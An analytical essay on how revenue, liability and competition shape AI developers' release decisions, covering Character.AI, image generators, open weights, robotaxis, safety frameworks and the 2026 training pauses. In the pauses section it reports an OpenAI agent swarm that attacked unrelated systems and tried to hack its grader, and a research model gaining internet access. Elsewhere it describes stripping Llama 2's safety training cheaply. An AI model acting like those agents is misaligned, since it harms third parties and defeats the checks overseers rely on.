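The mother of Sewell Setzer III filed the first lawsuit in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after sexualised conversations with a chatbot. Other families also sued, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged children to injure themselves and suggested that they murder their parents, according to Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). In October 2025, three years after its launch, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. The restriction was costly, since minors held more than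 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of the lawsuits in January 2026. They did not disclose the terms. The court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The families had also sued Google, arguing that Character.AI's founders developed the underlying technology there. Google had paid $2.7 billion in August 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire both founders.

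Google's refusal to release a chatbot only briefly kept such products from the public. Google lost two of its best engineers to a company that was willing to release one, paid a very large sum to get them back, and was still sued.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). However, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company considered its business unsustainable even without the legal costs. Monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, while computing alone cost $10 million a month in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company cut computing costs to about $7 million a month in the first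 eight months of 2026, but by August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

In December an auction valued what was left of Character.AI at little more than $52 million, compared with the $1 billion at which investors had valued the company in 2023. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. The sale still needs a court's approval, and the buyer will not receive minors' accounts or data. Forty attorneys general had asked for protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) says one of their worries was that a new owner could reverse the limits on minors.

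This resembles the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. The families sued after Google's deal had paid out the early investors, and the company that ran the chatbot was too poor to cover a large award. The families could also sue Google, which could pay, but they would not have had that option if the founders had come from a university instead.

The case is weaker evidence about cannibalisation. Few advertisers would pay to reach someone who wants to chat with a simulated historical figure, so Google had little revenue to lose from a role-playing chatbot, though it had a great deal of reputation to lose. De Freitas and Shazeer were also impatient to release their chatbot before they left Google, while colleagues who were content to wait presumably stayed. Some of the difference between the two companies may therefore come from who chose to work at each.

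### Image generators in 2022

Three companies developed systems that make pictures from written descriptions in 2022, and they treated the public in three different ways.

| | Google's Imagen | OpenAI's DALL-E 2 | Stability AI's Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or released | May 2022 | April 2022 | August 2022 |
| Public access that year | None, apart from plans for two narrow demos | Waiting list until 28 September | Anyone could download it |
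| Safeguards | Google kept the model to itself | Filtered training images, blocked prompts, limits on realistic faces | A filter that users could remove, and a licence that forbade harmful uses |
| Stated reason | Misuse, and offensive material in the training data | To learn from limited use first | Wide access to the technology |

Google said it withheld Imagen because it had trained the model partly on LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, which it warned contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Stability AI and its academic partners faced much the same problem with Stable Diffusion, which they trained on a larger collection from LAION, but they released the model.

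Stable Diffusion led to serious harm. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 AI-made images of child sexual abuse that broke British law on a single dark-web forum. Offenders on the forum favoured open models, which they could run and retrain at home. Stability AI removed more sexual material from the training data for its next version, released in November 2022, but many users kept the old one. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it overnight, as Microsoft did with Bing, but Stability AI gave up that option when it let people download Stable Diffusion.

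In an interview four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice-president of research at Google, said that letting people produce material in bulk without controls was not yet acceptable, and that it wouldn't be "responsible for us to be the people driving that". He admitted to O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, that the excitement over DALL-E was "a little bit annoying", because Google had developed much of the technology behind such systems.

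Fear of cannibalisation poorly explains why Google held back its image generator, Imagen. People who wanted a picture of an astronaut on a horse would probably not have clicked on an ad, so Imagen threatened almost none of Google's revenue. This makes it more likely that reputation, or a cautious culture, also had a lot to do with Google's decision to hold back LaMDA.

Image generators did put the sales of stock photo companies at risk. In September 2022 Getty Images banned AI-generated pictures from its library, citing legal concerns. Five weeks later its competitor Shutterstock, which had similar revenue at stake, announced that it would sell pictures made with DALL-E 2. Getty sued Stability AI in early 2023 and released its own generator that September, trained on its own photographs. It may have been waiting for a legally safe product, or protecting its sales until it could be paid for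 both photographs and generated pictures. Shutterstock's choice at least shows that a company in this position could expect to gain by moving first.

OpenAI dropped its waiting list for DALL-E 2 five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, saying its safeguards had improved. They may well have, but by then anyone OpenAI refused could use a competitor's model without safeguards, so the waiting list protected the public less than it had in April.

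### Giving models away

Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a model's weights can run it on their own computers, alter it, or remove its safeguards.

A developer that earns $500 million a year by selling access to a model might lose $300 million of that if it published the weights, because other companies could run the same model and charge less. To profit from publishing, it would need to gain more than $300 million in other ways, for example from outside programmers' improvements. A developer that sells no access would profit from any gain at all, leaving aside the cost of accidents.

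Meta earned its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, and a language model did not compete with either. It gave researchers access to its Llama model in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights online within about a week. That July, it published Llama 2 for commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a 2024 letter that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would for companies that did sell access.

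Zuckerberg also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, as it had depended on Apple's phones. Meta set stricter terms for the largest companies, requiring those with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission to use Llama 2.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by a hedge fund, released the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. It sold access at low prices, but had no large established business to protect. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer the year before that publishing research won respect and helped attract talented people. Those benefits might be worth more to a company trying to catch up than the revenue from selling access.

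The safeguards on these models were weak. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the safety training from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 soon after its release, and it refused none of them. Neither result measures actual harm. Open weights also let outsiders study a model's safety without the developer's permission. But a company can't take back weights it has published, and it suffers very little of the harm if someone misuses them.

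OpenAI and Meta both changed their approach to releasing models in 2025. On 5 August, OpenAI, which by then sold access to its models on a huge scale, released the weights of two models, the ones that would replace the fewest sales. Two days later it launched GPT-5, which was more capable, and kept its weights private. Meta moved in the other direction. Zuckerberg wrote in July that new safety concerns meant the company would have to be careful about what it published, and in December Bloomberg reported that Meta might sell access to its next model instead of giving it away.

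Meta's change fits the economic argument, since a company that plans to sell access to its models has a reason to stop giving them away. More capable models are also more dangerous to release, so safety would have pushed Meta the same way. Competition may have mattered too, because Llama was helping a competitor. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published versions of Llama that it had retrained on R1's answers.

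### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are useful for this comparison because companies and regulators count their crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber kept the car's built-in emergency braking switched off whenever its own system was driving, and the person behind the wheel was looking at a phone.

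Uber's cars had driven roughly three million miles. American drivers cause about one death every 85 million miles, so if Uber's cars had been equally safe, the chance of any death by then would have been about 3.5%. One death is too few to estimate a rate, but there were other signs of trouble. The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between human interventions in Arizona, while Alphabet's Waymo had averaged nearly 5,600 in California. The two companies tested on different roads, but that explains at most a small part of the gap.

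Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, had its worst accident in October 2023, when a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. Waymo kept expanding. Its researchers estimated that in 57 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

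Uber took the most risk of the three companies, even though it was the only one that already sold rides and should have been the most careful if fear of cannibalisation made companies cautious. Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, thought that a competitor with driverless cars could undercut Uber and destroy it. Uber was therefore a threatened incumbent, and it was also far behind in developing the technology. Waymo had no existing business selling rides or cars, but it had started years earlier and had Alphabet's money and name behind it. Its lead and Alphabet's reputation explain its patience better than fear of losing revenue does.

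### Cautious challengers and careless incumbents

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that delayed a release when it had no revenue to protect. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that it had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out. According to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), he said the company worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to make such systems safe. He called the decision to wait "very commercially expensive". Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and NDTV reports that the company lost an early lead in the market because of the delay.

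An executive describing his own restraint four years later is not a neutral source, but Anthropic gave a similar account in March 2023. It said that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research, and that it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A shortage of money may also have influenced the timing. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had led a $500 million investment in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022, which made a source of income more valuable.

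The release threshold given earlier depends only on a company's own profit, so it implies that a company with no existing business, like Anthropic, should accept almost any risk. Including managers' concern for outsiders corrects this. Suppose a successful release would earn 10, an accident would cause outsiders losses of 1,980, and the managers give those losses a twentieth of the weight they give the company's own. They would then act as if the company had 99 to lose, and would accept a risk of at most about 9%. Managers' values can therefore limit risk-taking as much as a large existing business does.

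Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot may not have slowed the race it wanted to avoid. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

OpenAI had also once been cautious when it had little revenue to lose. In 2019 it initially withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

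Large incumbents have also released products that went badly wrong. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, and withdrew the public demo after three days because it invented research papers and wrote convincing nonsense. In a more serious case, Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

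Meta's advertising business was worth far more than Character.AI, so it had more to lose from a scandal. But its chatbots were unlikely to replace any of its ad sales, and they would keep people on Facebook and Instagram for longer, which sells more ads. The replacement effect doesn't restrain an incumbent whose AI product adds to its main business, and in this case the risk to Meta's reputation was evidently not enough to make it careful. Families have since brought lawsuits against both Meta and OpenAI similar to those against Character.AI. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT was responsible for the death of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old in one of those cases.

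### How far a few cases can go

Google or its parent, Alphabet, is the cautious company in most of these comparisons. Google kept LaMDA and Imagen private, and its sister company Waymo expanded more slowly than it could have. Because all three cases come from Alphabet, they aren't independent evidence that incumbents are careful. They may only show that people at Alphabet are careful, or that a company its size expects regulators and journalists to punish its mistakes. Cannibalisation can't be the common cause, since Imagen and Waymo threatened almost none of Alphabet's existing revenue.

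Focusing on well-known cases also distorts the comparison. Character.AI is famous because children died, while hundreds of small companies released chatbots that, as far as anyone knows, hurt nobody, and these get little attention. Counting victims also makes large companies look worse, because they have more users who could be harmed. If a company with 20 million users and one with a billion each had ten known victims, the smaller company's product would be 50 times as dangerous per user. Nobody has published the figures needed to make that calculation for chatbots.

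The companies also differ in ways that matter as much as revenue. Robotaxi companies needed permits, but chatbot companies in 2022 did not. DeepSeek operates under Chinese law. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought a great deal about the dangers of AI, yet the two companies made opposite release decisions in the same year.

Comparing two products from the same company, Microsoft, avoids many of these difficulties. In search, where it was a challenger with little to lose, Microsoft quickly released a chatbot in Bing to the public in February 2023 and fixed the problems afterwards. It moved more slowly in office software, where it was the incumbent. In March it announced Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel and its other office programs, but it tested Copilot for months, starting with only about 20 business customers. It did not put Copilot on general sale to large businesses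 until November, at $30 a month per user on top of what they already paid. The managers, the lawyers and OpenAI's technology were largely the same for both products.

Businesses demand more testing than people trying out a free search engine, especially when an assistant can read their confidential files, so concern about quality explains part of the wait. Fear of cannibalisation probably explains little of it, because Copilot at that price added to Microsoft's office revenue instead of replacing it. Microsoft had most to fear from a Copilot that leaked a customer's documents or made up figures in a spreadsheet, which would have put the whole office business at risk.

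## How frontier developers behave once they have revenue to protect

OpenAI had hardly any sales to lose when it released ChatGPT. By the end of November 2026, its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, according to Fortune. Anthropic, which was still keeping its chatbot private when ChatGPT came out, reported a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $81 billion as of October 31, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes this figure from a filing with the US securities regulator. The run rate had grown by $10 billion in a month, and 11,900 customers were paying more than $100,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026).

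The gap between the two companies is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners. Axios reported in October that a widely quoted OpenAI figure of $70 billion also included the full value of partner sales.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both frontier developers, which train the most capable general AI models. They are not yet incumbents in quite the way Google is, because Google has profit to lose as well as sales. Anthropic told investors that it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter and was profitable on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). OpenAI took in about $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported.

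Frontier developers' franchise value lies mostly in profits that investors expect in the future. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), an amount that coincidentally matches its run rate. A disaster could destroy those expected profits, which gives the company a reason for caution that it didn't have in 2022.

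But Anthropic also has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. Of that, $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. Those payments average about $9 billion a month, while the company's revenue is a little under $7 billion a month. Anthropic therefore needs to keep growing, and much of the computing will cost the same whether or not it releases anything new. An incumbent with steady profits and few commitments can more easily delay a release.

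### What each way of charging rewards

Anthropic's largest source of revenue is developers, who pay for each token, or fragment of text, that its models process. Business contracts and consumer subscriptions come next, according to the investment site inter.capital. OpenAI has relied more on ChatGPT subscriptions and also sells ads.

Developers that charge by the token earn more from products that use many tokens, such as agents that write software for hours. This pricing could also discourage them from releasing more efficient models. Suppose a job takes 2 million tokens at $10 per million, so the customer pays $20. A new model needs 500,000 tokens and costs $20 per million, so the same job brings in $10. The developer loses revenue unless customers run at least twice as many jobs. It will probably release the efficient model anyway, because customers can easily switch to a competitor's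 model.

A flat monthly fee has the opposite effect. A developer profits from a subscriber who pays $20 and uses $8 of computing, but loses money if that subscriber's agent works all night and uses $40. Developers therefore limit use, or offer agents only on more expensive plans. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them on its higher-priced plans in September 2026 and opened them to $20 subscribers on 2 December. It may have waited to save computing, to sell expensive plans, or to find mistakes while fewer people used the agents.

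A company that sells the same model through both flat-fee subscriptions and usage-based pricing can cannibalise its own sales. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-fee plans with outside agent programs such as OpenClaw. Those who wanted to continue had to pay for what they used. Anthropic said it hadn't designed its subscriptions for the way these programs used its models. That is a reasonable complaint about computing costs, but the change also kept heavy users from replacing expensive tokens with a cheap subscription. This is the clearest case I know of in which a frontier developer restricted a product in a way that protected its existing sales, though it changed what people pay and didn't hold back a model.

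Advertising pays companies for users' attention, and works best on questions that lead to a purchase. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model a company deciding whether to put an ad in each answer to a free user. An ad brings in money immediately, while an ad-free answer makes the user more likely to return and eventually subscribe. The company should show the ad only if the ad earns more than the ad-free answer is worth in the long run.

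Suppose an ad would earn 4 cents, and leaving it out would raise the user's chance of subscribing by one in 2,000. If a subscriber is worth $100, leaving the ad out brings in 5 cents on average, so the company should leave it out. It should still show an ad worth $1 beside a question about car insurance.

Competition moves this threshold towards ad-free answers, because annoyed users can go elsewhere. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, companies that began with many ads and removed them later never gained as much as those that avoided ads from the start. In the basic model, however, users who leave never come back and subscribers never cancel, so early mistakes do more damage than they might in reality. The results still suggest why Anthropic, which has no ads, might see an advantage in staying that way, and why Google, which earns so much from each valuable search, might not.

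Personal agents pose a problem for companies that sell ads because, like Perplexity's shopping assistant, they don't look at ads as a person does. Meta had much more advertising revenue at risk than OpenAI, yet it released its agent, Muse, at about the same time as Dots came out. Mark Zuckerberg said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, CNA reported.

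This is some evidence against a strong fear of cannibalisation at Meta. The company may have been trying to pre-empt OpenAI, or it may expect advertisers to pay for a place among the agent's suggestions. Muse might also take very little revenue from Meta's ads, since people mostly see them while looking at friends' photos and videos rather than shopping.

### Models that few people can use

Both developers have kept models to themselves or shared them with selected users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix the flaws first. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced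 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

Concern about misuse is the best supported explanation for why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Anthropic described the model's dangerous abilities in detail and gave access to people who could use them for defence. A company that only wanted to protect revenue from its older models would have no reason to choose its first users this way.

A shortage of computing power could have contributed. Anthropic charged the selected users of Mythos Preview $25 per million input tokens, five times the price of its best public model, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. OpenAI had openly cited a shortage in February 2025, when it initially released GPT-4.5 only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of the chips it needed.

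A shortage of chips can make a company withhold a better model even if customers would pay more for it. Suppose an hour on a group of chips earns $3 when they run the old model. The new model needs five times as much computing for the same job and sells for four times the price, so the same hour earns only $2.40. With enough chips, the company would sell both models. While chips are scarce, it earns 60 cents less for every hour it gives to the new model. The new model is taking computing from the old one rather than customers, so more chips would solve the problem, though from outside it looks like cannibalisation.

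Developers also worry about distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI was already hiding its models' full reasoning in 2024 and cited competitive advantage as one reason. So there is good evidence that fear of copying affects what developers show their users. That fear is a weaker explanation for withholding a whole model from everyone, because a developer could instead check who its customers are and watch for suspicious use.

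There is little evidence that either company has withheld a model to protect sales of an older one. Customers who move to a new model usually keep paying the same developer, often at the same price or a higher one, but they may move to a competitor if the developer delays releasing it. Frontier developers therefore replace their own products every few months, much like the threatened incumbent in the economic models.

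Even if a developer doesn't sell a model, its engineers can use it to write code and run experiments, so the company may get further ahead while appearing to hold back. Withholding a model from customers reduces the risk that criminals will misuse it, but doesn't reduce the risks of using it to build a more powerful one.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Each of the leading developers has published a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. These frameworks may also reflect the influence of revenue, because several include conditions about what competitors do.

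OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

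Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was less specific. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said Google's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy has changed most, and the changes came while its revenue was growing very quickly.

| Version of Anthropic's policy | Approximate run-rate revenue | What could loosen its restrictions |
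|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $100 million | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI |
| October 2024 | Under $1 billion | Another developer reaching the same danger level without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | The strictest safeguards became recommendations for the industry, not promises that Anthropic would keep alone |

In the 2026 version of its safety policy, Anthropic no longer promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Time reported that the company would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

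This is the pattern one would expect if growing revenue made promises to stop more expensive to keep, but other factors may also explain it. The safeguards for more capable models turned out to be very hard for one company to achieve alone, and Congress had not passed a law requiring them of everyone. A company with no revenue might have reached the same conclusion, though it would have had less to gain from it.

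There is a reasonable argument for these conditions, since one developer's safeguards achieve less if criminals can already get the same help from a competitor's model. The argument is strongest if criminals all seek out the model with the weakest safeguards, and weaker if they stay with whichever model they already use. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a new competitor blocks only 90%. OpenAI could drop to 91% and still block more than the competitor, but it would let through nine times as many dangerous requests. OpenAI would have to judge whether that meaningfully increases the overall risk, while standing to save money from the change.

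OpenAI has since tightened other parts of its rules. In November 2026, it said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review covers the period when a model is powerful but not yet on sale, which rules about release tend to miss.

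### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It paused work again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses delayed future products but left existing ones on sale.

An earlier incident at OpenAI had also alarmed its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He thought a more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months, and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

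Anthropic's own slowdown came two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation and said the company had already postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic postponed it to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights from theft. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that he might extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

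Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier in the year. It promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model for research on more capable ones.

These steps put growth at risk more than existing revenue. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. In October, the company's monthly revenue was growing by about $800 million a month. If that growth stopped for six weeks and then resumed, Anthropic would then earn about $1.25 billion a month less than it otherwise would have, but it would keep the nearly $7 billion a month it already had. The real cost is probably much lower, because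 the current models can keep attracting customers.

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post from that month, called a pause by competitors "pretty convenient" for a company whose billions in revenue would continue in the meantime. A challenger with no product on sale would find the same pause much harder to survive.

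Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do serious damage, but the rise doesn't prove they welcomed it. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The company did not confirm them, and some experts doubted them, but investors may have been buying because of them.

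Some readers wondered whether Anthropic was really slowing down. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asked whether the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. RogerDearnaley thought moving so many researchers was a sacrifice a company would be unlikely to make just for appearances.

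### How much time the pauses buy

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind one of Gan's scenarios, estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep improving training methods with help from AI models, so the company can make up most of the lost time once pretraining starts. A waiting period on new models, however, slows the research itself.

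| Measure | Delay to AI that can do all AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI system. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The group wants a much longer slowdown under an international agreement, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate what a single company can achieve.

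The estimates measure only how long the danger is postponed. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth more than the estimated two or three days suggest. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing six weeks with Anthropic's lead over its competitors, while the AI Futures Project was estimating how much later dangerous AI would arrive, so the delay can be a large commercial sacrifice and still give the public very little extra time.

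Anthropic has given up revenue before. In 2025 it stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies, which Amodei said cost it several hundred million dollars. Its run rate was then about $5 billion. Amodei writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this sometimes happens but adds that at other times the company does not do the right thing, and that circumstances occasionally leave it no choice.

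### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei asked Congress to impose some of these restrictions on everyone. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside each company, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

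David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies might want to strengthen their position and keep out new competitors.

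Leading developers stand to gain from a slower pace and from compliance requirements. Karpf (2026) observed in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If a competitor needs three months to catch up at full speed, it needs six when everyone works at half speed, and the leader can charge for having the best model throughout. Compliance also takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue. An evaluation programme that costs $50 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

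The cost matters less if the rules cover only frontier models, because a start-up that can afford to train one can probably afford to test it. One of Amodei's proposals would also hurt the leader most. According to Lotz, Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test, a follower could train a model as good as the leader's and start using it immediately, while the leader had to wait. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose this.

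*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Each company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has since done so to a small extent. But competitors that agree to produce less, or more slowly, may break antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law would also prevent a company from joining an agreement and then secretly breaking it to get ahead.

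Anthropic's record on state law gives its critics a better argument. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a leaked bill drafted by the company in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The bill would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than passing nothing. A company that sells nationwide has an interest in replacing many state laws with one federal law it helped to write. A month later, Amodei wrote that in most areas federal law should set a minimum that states are free to exceed. He may have changed his mind or been responding to the criticism. The wording of any bill Anthropic supports in the new Congress will be better evidence of its position than either document.

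A proposal can serve the company that makes it and still be a good idea. For example, both banks and depositors benefit when depositors trust bank inspectors. Doubts about Anthropic's motives are a reason to examine who would pay for each rule and who would be exempt, but they don't show whether 60 days is a sensible waiting period.

### Competitors with less to lose

Leaders may stop holding back if followers catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down only if it expects the follower to slow down too once it has caught up. American developers are close together, and according to the essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Chinese models are usually no more than 6 to 12 months behind them.

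The risk of losing its lead may explain why Anthropic waits 14 days on its own but asks the government to make everyone wait 90. If its lead is three months, a 14-day wait uses up about a sixth of it, while a 90-day wait could use up all of it unless competitors waited too.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely. Suppose its leaders think AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly, but a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is sound if the numbers are right, but the leaders of every company could believe the same thing. If they all do, none will stop, even though all would prefer that everyone did.

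The heads of other developers have publicly supported a slowdown. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay. But a developer that is behind gives up nothing by voicing support, and it may gain if the leading developer slows down first. Stronger evidence of its willingness to slow down would be delaying a model it could sell. OpenAI's September pause is the closest example so far, but it followed OpenAI's own safety failure, so it shows little about whether a competitor's slowdown alone would lead OpenAI to do the same.

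### Liability and insurance

By Shavell's reasoning, liability now restrains the largest developers more than it did in 2022, but it restrains a poorly funded follower much less. Liability alone therefore mainly holds back the companies that already have the most to lose. It also works poorly for the largest disasters, and it cannot make a foreign developer with no assets within a court's reach pay.

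Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation to it. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that developers should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying the new rules should not protect them from lawsuits. This would prevent companies from accepting mild regulation in exchange for immunity, which is one worry people have about regulatory capture.

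Compulsory insurance could make smaller developers take into account more of the harm they might cause, but insurers have been reluctant to provide much cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, an amount the company now earns in little more than two days. One source said the actual cover was much lower.

One solution is to pool liability, as American nuclear operators do. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators share the excess up to a limit. A similar pool for frontier developers would give Anthropic and Google a financial reason to object when a smaller competitor cut back on safety. It could also give them an excuse to keep competitors out, so someone other than the members would have to decide who could join.

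### Testing and disclosure

Mandatory testing is more useful than liability for dealing with competitors that have less to lose. A follower with no assets would have to pass the same tests as the leader, and could not release a system with poor safeguards and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

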